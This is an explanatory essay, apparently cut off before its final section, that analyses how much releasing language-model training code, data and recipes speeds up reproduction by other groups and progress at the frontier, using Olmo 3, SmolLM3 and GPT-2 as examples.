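# How much publishing training code and data speeds up AI progress

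## What developers publish and what a counterfactual speed-up means

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in it, and can then answer questions, write software or hold a conversation. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba build these models, as do some universities and non-profit institutes. Some developers sell access to the finished model and disclose almost nothing about how they made it, while others give away the model, the software that trained it and even the text it learned from. Anyone who wants to build a comparable model can start from whatever is public and will presumably finish sooner than someone who has to work everything out alone, though it is hard to establish how much sooner. The amount of time saved matters to a long-running dispute over open publication. Supporters think faster development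 benefits science and competition, while opponents think it is harmful because they fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe.

### How a developer builds a model

Olmo 3, a family of models released in November 2025 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, is a convenient example because Ai2 documented every stage of its development. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of about nine trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, scientific papers, program code and similar sources. Cleaning such a pool mostly means removing duplicates, poor pages, and passages that give away the answers to tests the developer will later use to judge the model. Ai2 drew a mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens from the pool. The proportions of code, mathematics and other text in that mixture are a research finding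 that takes many experiments to reach.

The training code has to spread the arithmetic over hundreds of chips and keep them all busy. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), Ai2's code runs the chips at about 41 per cent of their theoretical peak. Engineering of this kind affects how long the rest of the work takes. *Olmo 3*, Ai2's release announcement, reports that a round of improvements raised the speed of one late stage of training from 881 tokens a second to 2,949. A group with the older code would wait more than three times as long for the same tokens.

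Developers test ideas in small training runs first because trying every idea at full size would be too expensive. The largest such run for the Olmo 3 base model trained a model with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. A model that small guesses almost at random on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so its scores can't be used to distinguish a good data mixture from a bad one. Ettinger and colleagues instead measured how much probability the small model gives to the correct answer, which improves well before the score does. They checked the method on 25 small models of their own and 70 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

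The main run then trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens over about 45 days, using 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips at first and 1,024 later. Two short stages followed, one on harder material such as mathematics and code and one on very long documents. Before the main run, the developer must choose the hyperparameters, settings such as the number of layers, the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments) and the learning rate (how large each adjustment is). Good values can be hard to guess. The peak learning rate for the 32-billion model was twice that for the 7-billion model. Ettinger and colleagues call this unintuitive, and the 32-billion model's larger batch size only partly explains it.

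The result, a base model, continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Later fine-tuning, called post-training, makes it useful. The Olmo 3 team trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at problems. This took about nine days, much of it spent on repeated runs because the team had little theory to guide it. For the first step alone, it tried four learning rates side by side.

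The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, which comes to $2.75 million at two dollars per chip-hour. Ettinger and colleagues say this is the time it takes to apply a recipe they already had, and that substantial new research ideas could make it much longer. A published recipe can replace the search that came before training, but someone who reproduces the model must still train it, so most of the 56 days remain.

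### From a paper to a full release

A developer can publish something at each stage, and any of it can also go into a paper in summary form.

| Stage | What a developer can publish | What Ai2 published for Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | List of sources, filtering code, the text itself | Source pools, the exact mixtures, the tools for cleaning and removing duplicates, and smaller samples for groups with less computing power |
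| Training code | The software and its measured speed | The code for the main run and for post-training |
| Small test runs | The tests, and what each comparison showed | The test suite and many of the comparisons |
| Main run | Hyperparameters, logs, intermediate checkpoints, final weights | All of these, at 7 and 32 billion parameters |
| Later fine-tuning | Example answers, preference pairs, problem sets, weights after each step | All of these, for several variants of the model |

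A log is the running record of a training run, including how the model's prediction error falls. It helps people reproducing a model notice faults early, perhaps within days, because the new run's error departs from the published curve. Without the log, a fault might show up only in the finished model. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through training. Checkpoints are more useful for research than for reproduction. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of how models pick up language during training, used 21 checkpoints from Olmo 3's first stage alone.

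A fully open release includes the model's trained parameters (its weights), the training code, the training data and the recipe. Ai2 describes Olmo 3 as such a release, and the European Open Source AI Index, whose compilers check releases item by item, lists both the base model's data and the fine-tuning data of a later version, Olmo 3.1, as available. Most models that people call open come with much less. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model, adapt it, or train another model on its outputs (distillation). Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B this way, without publishing the base model from which it made the finished one. The weights do not show which text the model was trained on, in what order, or what its developers tried and dropped. Many releases fall between the two kinds, because a company can withhold its data and still describe its methods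 at length in a paper.

In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published the Open Source AI Definition, which sets out what a developer must release for an AI system to count as open source. InfoQ (2024) summarised its three requirements: the parameters, the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and "data information", an account of the data's sources, selection, labelling and processing that is detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Open Source Initiative's own gloss also lists all legally shareable training data among the components, and slides from OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, likewise include the actual dataset "when allowed". The common summary, that the definition requires a description of the data but not the data, is therefore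 only nearly right. A developer may withhold text that it has no right to pass on, provided that it describes that text well. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, explained at the time that whole datasets are hard to share in practice and that a stricter rule would have disqualified much otherwise open work, though it acknowledged that some people disagree.

"Substantially equivalent" is close to what reproduction means, which is training one's own model to match an earlier model's capability. But the test doesn't limit how long the skilled person may take, so a release could satisfy it whether it leaves that person with a week of preparation or a year.

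### What developers publish now

Very few prominent releases come near this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026 edition) reviews sixteen notable open releases and finds none that ships the data recipe the definition asks for. The basis for the count is somewhat unclear. Beside it, Mozilla prints the Open Source Initiative's older ten-point definition of open-source software, which does not mention training data. And since Ai2 did publish its data, either Olmo 3 was not among the sixteen or Mozilla set a stricter bar than most readers would expect. The count covers only the best-known models, and fully open ones do exist outside that group. The same edition opens with praise for a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. A permissive licence is also not enough to meet the definition. According to the initiative's *The AI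 Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence that the initiative approves, but this does not mean that they meet its definition for AI.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of disclosure, scored thirteen companies, including closed developers, on 100 yes-or-no indicators, twenty of which concern training data. The average score was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the fall from 2024 comes from changes to the index. The team rewrote the indicators in 2025, made several of them harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time, two of which tied for last place, according to Stanford CRFM's public summary of the same edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21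 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed in 2024 how much computation it had used to train its model, but did not in 2025. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Meta issued no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

Open weights are a poor guide to what else a developer publishes. Of the five open-weight developers in the index, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. Even a high score does not guarantee a reproducible model. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, yet in January 2025 OSPO Alliance had listed IBM's Granite models among those that fail the Open Source AI Definition. The two assessments are eleven months apart and may concern different versions. They also measure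 different things, because companies earn points in the index for disclosing facts, many of which concern policies and usage and would not help anyone train a model.

Research papers are the other channel, and the evidence about them is thinner. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), in The Next Web, relays the claim. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an Investing.com article, adds that the new rules include a six-month embargo on certain papers and several rounds of approval. The embargo applies to "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), where one researcher also doubts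 that the company would now release the transformer papers. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the architecture of nearly all large language models, including Olmo 3. All three accounts rely on one newspaper report with unnamed sources, and the policy may have changed since. If the report is right, an embargo does less damage to outsiders than a refusal to publish, because it delays them by six months at most, and less if somebody else publishes the idea in the meantime, while the delay from a refusal has no fixed limit.

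### Counterfactual speed-up

The counterfactual speed-up of a publication is how much earlier some event happens than it would have without that publication. Only one of these two cases occurs, so the speed-up always has to be estimated.

Without a given publication, people would fall back on the next-best source, such as their own experiments, another group's paper, a new employee who knows the method, or a leak. Suppose a group would have needed a year of experiments to develop a published data recipe itself. If a rival would have published an equally good recipe four months later, the group would have stopped experimenting then, so the publication saved it about four months rather than a year.

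A counterfactual estimate must also specify what the developer withholds. A developer that withholds its code may still publish a paper, and one that withholds the paper may still announce the result. From the announcement alone, other developers can learn that the result is possible and worth money, which is sometimes what they most needed to know. An estimate of the code's contribution should therefore remove only the code and keep the paper and the announcement. Removing all three will give a larger number, because it measures their combined effect.

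The definition also leaves open which event happens sooner. There are at least three candidates, which people easily confuse: the date a particular group reproduces the model, the date anyone first reproduces it, and the date the world's most capable model reaches a given level. The invented figures below show how much the first two dates can differ.

| Group | Months to reproduce, without the release | With the release | Months saved |
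|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 30 | 12 | 18 |

The average group saves nine months, but the first reproduction comes only two months earlier, moving from month 8, when A would have managed it alone, to month 6, when B does it with help. In general, the first reproduction comes forward by at least the time the release saves the group that would have been first without it (here A, one month), and by at most the time it saves the group that is first with it (here B, eight months). Weak or inexperienced groups in a study can therefore save a lot of time while the date of the first reproduction hardly changes. That date is enough to work out how long a capability stays in one company's hands, but working out how many actors hold it requires the dates for all the groups.

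Neither date is a good measure of progress at the frontier, the highest capability that any model has at a given time. A reproduction by definition matches a model that already exists. If the original developer in the example brings out its next, better model in month 12 with or without the release, the frontier has gained nothing, however much time A, B and C have saved. Publication moves the frontier only if the material contains something that the leading developers lacked, or helps another group to overtake them or make a discovery that they adopt. Current practice makes complete recipes less likely to contain something the leaders lacked. The four highest-scoring models on the capability index that Mozilla reproduces for 1 September 2026 were all closed. By its makers' own tests, Olmo 3 is the strongest fully open reasoning model of its size and comes close to open-weight models of that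 size, but that is still far from the best model in the world. Publication could still affect the frontier, since a single method can be new and valuable even when the model it came with is modest. But one would need separate evidence of that effect, because the time that reproducers save does not show it.

### Multiple discovery

Crediting the first publication of an important method with everything that followed can overstate its effect, because different people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both developed the calculus. Darwin had been working on natural selection for some twenty years when, in 1858, he received a manuscript from Alfred Russel Wallace that contained essentially the same theory. If Darwin had never published, the world would have had the idea from Wallace with hardly any delay, though without the mass of evidence in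 *On the Origin of Species*. Such coincidences are likely wherever many people work on the same problems with the same tools and the same earlier literature, as language model researchers generally do.

Olmo 3 illustrates how a counterfactual speed-up might be measured. Ettinger and colleagues compare it with several other fully open models, including Stanford's Marin, the Swiss Apertus, and LLM360's K2-V2. LLM360 uploaded an updated version of K2-V2 in January 2026, two months after Olmo 3 came out. It scores 72.9 on their collection of mathematics tests, compared with 61.9 for the Olmo 3 base model, and is about level on code. For a group that wanted a complete recipe for a model that good at mathematics, the next-best source was therefore perhaps two months away. This estimate is rough. K2-V2 has more than twice as many parameters, so it wouldn't help a group that can only afford a smaller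 model. And if LLM360 learned from Ai2's releases, K2-V2 might also have come out later without them.

Being first is a misleading measure for other reasons too. Other developers may already know a method when it is first published. If three competitors already use it in secret, they gain nothing from the publication, while an outsider may gain years. A later publication can also matter more than an earlier one if the earlier is a sketch and the later comes with working code. The historical record of multiple discovery is also incomplete, which makes whoever came first look more important than they were. Researchers who read that someone has solved their problem usually stop working on it, so the discoveries they would have made a few months later are never recorded.

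## How a release shortens one group's project, in theory

Suppose a group has the money and chips to build a model comparable to an existing one. A release may save the group a lot of work, but the model comes out sooner only if the group would otherwise have had to wait for that work to finish.

### What each item saves

The least a developer can publish is an announcement of its result, which mostly affects whether and when a competing group starts its own project. A group that doesn't know whether a method works has to weigh the cost of trying it against the chance of failure. For example, a project might cost $10 million and be worth $30 million if it succeeded. A group that gives it a one in five chance expects only $6 million back, so it doesn't start. If a competitor then announces the result, the group may raise its estimate to nine in ten and expect $27 million, so it goes ahead.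 It may begin a year earlier than it otherwise would have, even though it has learned nothing about how the method works. Knowing that the result is possible also helps during the project, because the group will look for its own mistake when an experiment fails, where it might otherwise have decided the idea was bad and dropped it. If the announcement includes a score, the group also has a target.

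Other groups learn the most from an announcement when the obvious approach works and they lacked only the confidence to pay for it. If the result depends on an unusual trick, they learn only that some trick exists, and may spend months on the wrong ones. An announcement can even slow a group down, because a company that expects to come second may give up.

Published hyperparameters reduce the number of test runs a group needs. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, reports how much computing such runs took for SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. The team made over 100 test runs, which took 115,200 chip-hours. Another 46,080 went on debugging and on restarting the main run. Together these equal 58 per cent of the 276,480 chip-hours that the main run used. The tests ran on half as many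 chips as the main run and took at least 25 days, compared with 30 for the main run, though some of them took place while it was under way.

A group with a published recipe can skip much of this search and instead check that the recipe works for its own model. Developers do this routinely. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba's first Qwen models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 started from that of DeepSeek-V3. Ai2 did the same with its own earlier work. Ettinger and colleagues kept the hyperparameters of Olmo 2 largely unchanged, developed the rest of the recipe on models with seven billion parameters or fewer, and then applied it "rapidly" to the 32-billion-parameter model.

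The group still has to check the recipe, because one that works for one model may fail for another. Hugging Face had a working recipe from SmolLM2 but had to retest all of it for SmolLM3, which is about twice the size. Other researchers had recommended that program code make up a quarter of the training text. When the SmolLM3 team tried that proportion, scores on English-language tests fell significantly, and the team settled on 10 per cent.

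The benefit of one more set of published values is also limited. In DeepSeek's experiments, as recounted by Hugging Face, performance stayed nearly the same over a broad range of learning rates and batch sizes, so a rough guess is often good enough. The SmolLM3 team compared three optimizers (the rules that turn a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters) and chose the standard one at ordinary settings. A group that copied common practice would have made much the same choice without the tests. Common practice is already public, since the playbook lists the settings of eight models side by side.

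Published training code saves a group engineering work and, perhaps more importantly, debugging. Megatron-LM, Nvidia's public training software, has about 269,000 lines, and Hugging Face's own Nanotron has 66,000. Hugging Face says that writing its own software made sense in its case but took a great deal of expertise and time, including time to fix bugs and add missing features. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, instead modified TorchTitan, a smaller public program. When code has been in use for a while, its users have probably found its worst faults. The SmolLM3 team had already finished its tests when it discovered a bug in how its software divided work among chips. The team suspects, but has not confirmed, that this bug made two of the three optimizers unstable at full size. Anyone who uses the corrected code avoids both the bug and the misleading test results.

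BLOOM, an older project, gives some idea of the total labour. Hugging Face launched the collaboration after OpenAI's GPT-3 came out, to build an open equivalent. Dozens of contributors spent a year on the training software, the text collection and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The absence of released code does not account for the whole year, because the work included data and the contributors already had DeepSpeed, a public training library from Microsoft.

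Released training data saves a group the work of collecting and filtering its own. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 mainly on existing datasets, two of which, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, together supplied 5.1 trillion tokens of English web text. Some kinds of text are much harder to assemble than web pages. To teach Olmo 3 to handle long documents, Ai2 had to convert scientific papers from PDFs into plain text. Ettinger and colleagues describe the result, with 22.3 million documents of more than 8,000 tokens each, as the largest open collection for long-context research. A group that downloads it can skip the conversion.

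A group that has only the dataset files still has to work out how much of each dataset to use. The SmolLM3 team tested five ratios of FineWeb-Edu to DCLM, training on 100 billion tokens for each, and found that roughly equal parts worked best, as they had for SmolLM2. The release announcement, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, links to the exact proportions for every stage of training, so other groups can start from those.

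Published training logs can help other groups avoid wasting time on failed runs. Hugging Face restarted the main SmolLM3 run after one trillion tokens, which is nearly three days of work for 384 chips at the run's average pace, and needed about a week in all to recover. If it had spotted the problem after a tenth of those tokens by comparing its run with a published log, it would have saved most of the three days, though perhaps not the time spent finding the cause. But a log is hard to use on its own, because a model's prediction error depends on the text and the tokenizer. Error is lower on Wikipedia than on ordinary web pages, for example. A group that trains on different data therefore can't tell whether a gap between its own error curve and the published one indicates a problem, so logs save the most time for groups that also have the data and the recipe.

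Accounts of what went wrong can also save a group time, but research papers usually omit them. Hugging Face reports that in its earlier projects, automated methods for choosing the data mixture did no better than careful manual tests. A group that trusts this finding can skip the weeks it would take to test those methods itself.

### What no release saves

A group with all of these items still needs chips. Hugging Face had secured 384 Nvidia H100 chips for about a month, and that determined the length of SmolLM3's training, 11 trillion tokens. The company estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. If so, public knowledge has already removed much of the need for a large team, and hardware is the main remaining need.

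A release also doesn't eliminate the main training run. Faster code can shorten the run, but once a group's code is as fast as the original developer's, training on the same number of tokens with the same chips takes the group as long as it took the developer.

The code must also suit the group's own machines. Ai2's software is fast partly because it uses routines written for the most demanding calculations, and a group with a different make of chip may have to replace them. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first model in Ai2's series, describes a release with checkpoints from several types of hardware, so the same software can run on more than one. Clusters also fail in different ways. Ettinger and colleagues report that an unstable cluster stretched one stage of Olmo 3's later training over several days, although a single round took about 18 hours, and that the reinforcement learning runs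 lost at least a day.

### The speed-up as a difference between two dates

The counterfactual speed-up for a group *a* is

S(*a*) = W(*a*) − R(*a*)

where R(*a*) is the date on which the group finishes with the release and W(*a*) the date on which it finishes without it. In the case without the release, the group turns to its next-best source, so W(*a*) is the date that this source allows.

A release tends to save little time for very capable groups, which would soon have worked out the same things themselves, or for very weak ones, which can't use what they are given. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call the range between them a "Goldilocks zone". They were writing about people who might misuse AI research, but the reasoning applies to anyone who wants to reproduce a model. The zone depends on what is released. A new insight helps strong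 groups that could not quite have reached it alone. Code is more useful to less skilled groups, because skilled ones can often reconstruct it from the paper, and finished weights are most useful to groups that cannot afford to train a model.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. One team in a group takes three months to prepare the data while another takes four to write the training code. Testing can begin only when both are ready, and takes two months. The main run then takes three. Without any release, the project takes 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 months. Released code reduces the code work to one month, for adapting the software to the group's machines. Released data reduces the data work to half a month.

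| What is public | Data work | Code work | Tests can begin after | Project ends after | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Code only | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Data only | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Code and data | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The code and data jobs run in parallel, so the slower one determines when the project ends. Releasing only the data saves the data team two and a half months of work but doesn't finish the model any sooner, because everyone is still waiting for the code. Releasing only the code removes three months of work but shortens the project by only one month, because the group must then wait for the data. When both are public, neither job holds up the other for long, and the project ends three months earlier.

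Testing is different, because the group does no other work at the same time. If published hyperparameters cut the tests from two months to half a month, the group would save the full month and a half, whatever else was public. Because other tasks run in parallel, adding up the hours of labour or computing that a release makes unnecessary can overstate the time saved, by an amount that depends on how the group organises its work. The example also assumes that the data team can't help with the code. If it could, releasing the data would free people for the slower job and save some time.

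### Dividing the credit

Two simple ways of dividing the three months saved between the code and the data give totals that don't equal three. One is to remove each item in turn. Without the code, the project would end at month 9 instead of month 6, so the code seems to account for three months. Without the data, it would end at month 8, so the data seems to account for two, which brings the total to five. The other is to add up what each item saves alone, which gives only one month.

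The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids both errors. An item's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the items already present, averaged over every order in which the items could be added.

| Order of arrival | Added by code | Added by data |
|---|---|---|
| Code, then data | 1 | 2 |
| Data, then code | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

The code gets two months of credit and the data gets one. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay that recommends this rule over simple counterfactuals, lists the properties that uniquely define it: the shares always add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, the order in which contributors arrive doesn't matter, and a contributor that never changes anything gets nothing.

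The shares depend on what one counts as a separate contributor. In the essay's example of a vaccination campaign, a charity's share of the credit falls from 250,000 people to about 45,000 when the government is treated as ten necessary agencies instead of one. Similarly, if the code came in two packages and the group needed both to save any time, the packages would together receive two and a third months and the data only two thirds of a month, although the project would end on the same day. The release in this invented example saves three months however they are divided, and the division is a convention. It is useful for deciding whom to thank or fund, but predicting what will happen if a developer withholds its data requires comparing the project's end dates with and without that data.

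### When someone else would have published

Without the release, a group might not have to do all the work itself, because another developer may already have published a substitute or may publish one later. *OLMo* acknowledges that two earlier projects, BLOOM and Pythia, had released their training code and data along with checkpoints, so by 2024 a group without Ai2's release would not have had to start from nothing.

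Suppose that in the worked example another developer publishes equivalent code and data two months after the original release. Without the original release, the group would have spent two months on its own code and data and then switched to the other developer's. Adapting the code would take one month, so testing would begin after month 3 and the project would end at month 8. With the original release, it ends at month 6. The speed-up is therefore two months, compared with three when no other release was available.

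A release generally can't speed up a group's project by more than the wait for an equivalent substitute, because without the release the group could wait for the substitute and then do the same work later. The speed-up also can't exceed the time the release saves compared with the group doing the work itself, which is three months in this example.

| Equivalent release arrives after | Project ends without the original | Speed-up from the original |
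|---|---|---|
| 1 month | month 7 | 1 month |
| 2 months | month 8 | 2 months |
| 3 months | month 9 | 3 months |
| Never | month 9 | 3 months |

The cap holds only if the substitute is as good as the original and the group notices it and is willing to switch. A group that has written half of its own software may be reluctant to discard it, and then the original would have saved it more than two months. If the second developer borrowed from the first, as LLM360 may have done from Ai2, the substitute would have come later without the original, so the cap should be higher.

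Credit is harder to assign when one release can substitute for another. Suppose developer A publishes a release and developer B later publishes a substitute. The group would lose two months without A's release, nothing without B's, and three months without either. The Shapley rule credits A with two and a half months and B with half a month. This rule differs most from removing one release at a time when many developers can do the same thing. *Shapley values* gives the example of ten people who each reproduce GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and make it freely available, with harmful results. None of the ten makes a difference, because the other nine would have released it anyway, but the harm still occurs. The Shapley rule assigns each person a tenth of the harm.

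For a related reason, Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard the possibility that another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers sometimes cite that possibility to argue that their own publication can do little harm. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to take. Their concern is reasonable, because if all ten developers argue from what the other nine will do, all ten publish, even if each would prefer that nobody did. But asking what everyone should do does not predict the effect of one developer's choice. In the example, a rule requiring both A and B to withhold would delay the group by three months, while A's decision to withhold on its own would delay it by two. Which figure is relevant depends on whether A can influence B, by agreement, by example or through a law that covers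 them both.

### Delay instead of secrecy

The same arithmetic applies when a developer delays its release, because the alternative to publishing now is publishing later. If A holds back its code and data for one month, the group in the example finishes at month 7 instead of month 6. If A waits two months, the group finishes at month 8. A delay of three months or more has the same effect on this group as permanent secrecy, because the group's own work would be ready just as soon. If B publishes after two months anyway, A cannot delay the group further by waiting longer than that.

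Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on some papers would delay some groups more than others. A group that could work out a paper's contents in two months would lose at most two months, while one that could never work them out would have to wait the full six. The embargo would not delay a group that starts its project in the seventh month, when the paper is already public, but permanent secrecy could slow that group too.

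The dispute over GPT-2 was partly about this point. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but held back the weights of its larger versions for some months, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce false news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, they wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that partial publication was futile. Their model limited what the rest of OpenAI's delay could achieve. But the delay may still have achieved something before then, since most people who might have wanted the weights could not have reproduced them.

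OpenAI had also announced the result at once, which strongly affects how long a delay lasts in practice. Suppose the group in the worked example would not start until it knew the result was possible. If A announces the result immediately but holds back its code and data for six months, the group starts at once, does all the work itself and finishes at month 9. If A says nothing for six months and then publishes everything, the group starts at month 6 with the code and data and finishes at month 12. Compared with publishing everything immediately, withholding only the code and data delays the group by three months, and six months of complete silence delays it by six.

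## When faster reproductions speed up the whole field, in theory

Faster reproductions can advance the frontier only indirectly, if followers go on to overtake the leading developers or change what the leaders do. Leaders may adopt improvements that followers discover, and a release lets more people look for them. Leaders may also hurry when they see their lead shrinking.

### What followers can give back

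Suppose a university group changes the training method of a fully open model and finds that the change halves the cost of training. If the group publishes the method, a leading company can use it in its next model. The university can't afford to test whether the method works at the company's scale, but if it does, publishing it brings the frontier forward by however long the company would otherwise have taken to get the method.

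A discovery that depends on several ideas becomes more likely as more people search and share what they find. A footnote in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2016 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* gives a toy model of this. A new system needs *k* key ideas, and a researcher who works for *y* years finds each one with probability 1 − e^(−*ry*), where *r* is the rate at which ideas arrive. Someone working alone must find all *k*, so the probabilities multiply and the chance of success becomes very small.

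Bostrom uses the model to show that secrecy favours large groups, but it also shows that sharing can speed up the whole field. Suppose three ideas are necessary and each of ten groups has a one in five chance of finding any given idea within a year. If they all keep their findings secret, the chance that at least one group has all three ideas by the end of the year is about 8 per cent, compared with 71 per cent if they share everything.

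Suppose that one of the ten is a leading company with a four in five chance of finding each idea. Working alone, it has a 51 per cent chance of finding all three. If the other nine publish and the company doesn't, its chance rises to 92 per cent, so a leader can gain from others' openness without publishing its own work. These figures probably overstate the benefit of sharing, because the model treats the groups' searches as independent, while real groups read the same papers and often try the same things. The model also leaves out the chips needed to test an idea.

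Some evidence suggests that a release brings in more researchers. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) combined publication records with data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a significant rise in research activity among language model researchers after Meta released its LLaMA model. This gives the leaders more to draw on, although some of the extra work may have been about LLaMA itself and of little use to a company with a better model.

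### Access and performance

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of an advance that makes training cheaper. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. They write performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is spending, *f*ₕ converts spending into computation and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. Cheaper chips improve *f*ₕ, while better methods improve *f*ₐ. Publishing a method improves *f*ₐ for everyone who didn't already have the method.

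This example uses three developers with invented budgets and a newly published method that doubles what each dollar of training achieves. Before the method was published, reaching capability X required $150 million of training.

| Developer | Budget | What the budget is worth with the method, at the old efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Large | $1,000 million | $2,000 million |
| Medium | $100 million | $200 million |
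| Small | $10 million | $20 million |

The medium developer can now reach X (the access effect). The large developer could already reach X, and now trains a model that would previously have cost $2 billion (the performance effect). It still has ten times as much effective compute as the medium developer.

If the large developer had already been using the method in secret, its budget would already have been worth $2,000 million. Publication would still give the medium developer X and narrow the gap between the two from twentyfold to tenfold, but it would not advance the frontier. Most reproductions probably resemble this case, because the leaders have usually moved beyond the model being copied.

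Pilz and colleagues assume in the simplest version of their model that every developer benefits from each advance. They then drop this assumption because leading companies make many of the advances themselves and increasingly keep them secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. If outsiders publish and leaders don't, the leaders can use both the public methods and their own, so their lead can grow even while public knowledge improves. Leaders have also increased their spending much faster than others. Followers catch up mainly where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field has almost nothing left to gain.

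### Bostrom's argument about speed

Bostrom divides the case for openness into two questions: whether it speeds up AI development and deployment, and whether that speedup is desirable. He mostly uses "openness" to mean releasing all relevant code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

His short-term argument about speed is that giving away software or an algorithm lets more people use it at little extra cost, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. In 2016 he expected only a small effect, since so much was already public. Leading companies now disclose much less, so releasing their current methods would probably change more than it would have then. But the argument only establishes that existing techniques spread sooner, which answers the part of his question about deployment. It doesn't establish whether anyone develops a better model sooner.

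Over a longer period, which Bostrom calls the medium term, companies can change how much they invest in research. Economists in a tradition going back to Joseph Schumpeter argue that companies invest partly because they expect some monopoly profit from what they discover. A law or professional norm that forced them to publish would reduce that profit, so they might invest less.

Openness would also make the remaining research more productive, because fewer groups would duplicate each other's work. Suppose a rule cuts research spending by 30 per cent. If progress is proportional to spending, research must become 43 per cent more productive per dollar to make up for the cut. If progress rises only with the square root of spending, because the best projects get money first, a 20 per cent productivity gain is enough. Nobody has measured the spending cut or the productivity gain well enough to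 say whether a real rule would speed up progress or slow it down.

Companies would still have some reasons to invest even if they all had to publish. Bostrom mentions that a company needs its own researchers to understand other people's work, that the originator of an idea gets a head start because copying takes time, and that a company may own something the new idea makes more valuable. Talented researchers also prefer employers who let them publish. He concludes that the effect of a general rule could be positive or negative.

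He is more optimistic about a developer that chooses to be more open, because other companies are still free to keep secrets. Habibi's data suggest that commercial developers consider profit when they make this choice. A model that was 10 points better (on a 100-point benchmark) than the best existing open one was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. A company that releases a model has presumably judged that outside improvements are worth more to it than the lost sales, so it still has a reason to invest.

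Its competitors may react differently. In Habibi's theoretical model, both small and large firms may profit from developing a new AI model when the best free one is mediocre, but usually only large firms do when the free one is good. Bostrom cites an older growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free innovation can displace so much commercial research that growth falls. Progress at the frontier slows little if the discouraged firms were far behind, and more if one of them would have overtaken the leaders.

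Developers can also respond to a law requiring openness by changing their prices. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer whose customers get better at adapting its model the more they use it. The developer charges little at first, because that experience will keep customers from leaving later. If a law requires full openness, competing models become so easy to adopt that the developer can't keep its customers this way. It therefore raises its price immediately, and customers may do less with the model than before the law. This can leave society worse off, though the problem can disappear if customers can apply their experience to another model. The paper holds the quality of the underlying models fixed, so its result concerns how people use AI and can't show that a mandate would slow progress at the frontier.

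Bostrom's best guess is that voluntary openness speeds up progress, particularly openness about basic research or better methods rather than finished products. This seems reasonable for a release that contains something new. He also expects small increases in openness to have a modest effect, at most, on the speed of AI development.

### When the lead shrinks

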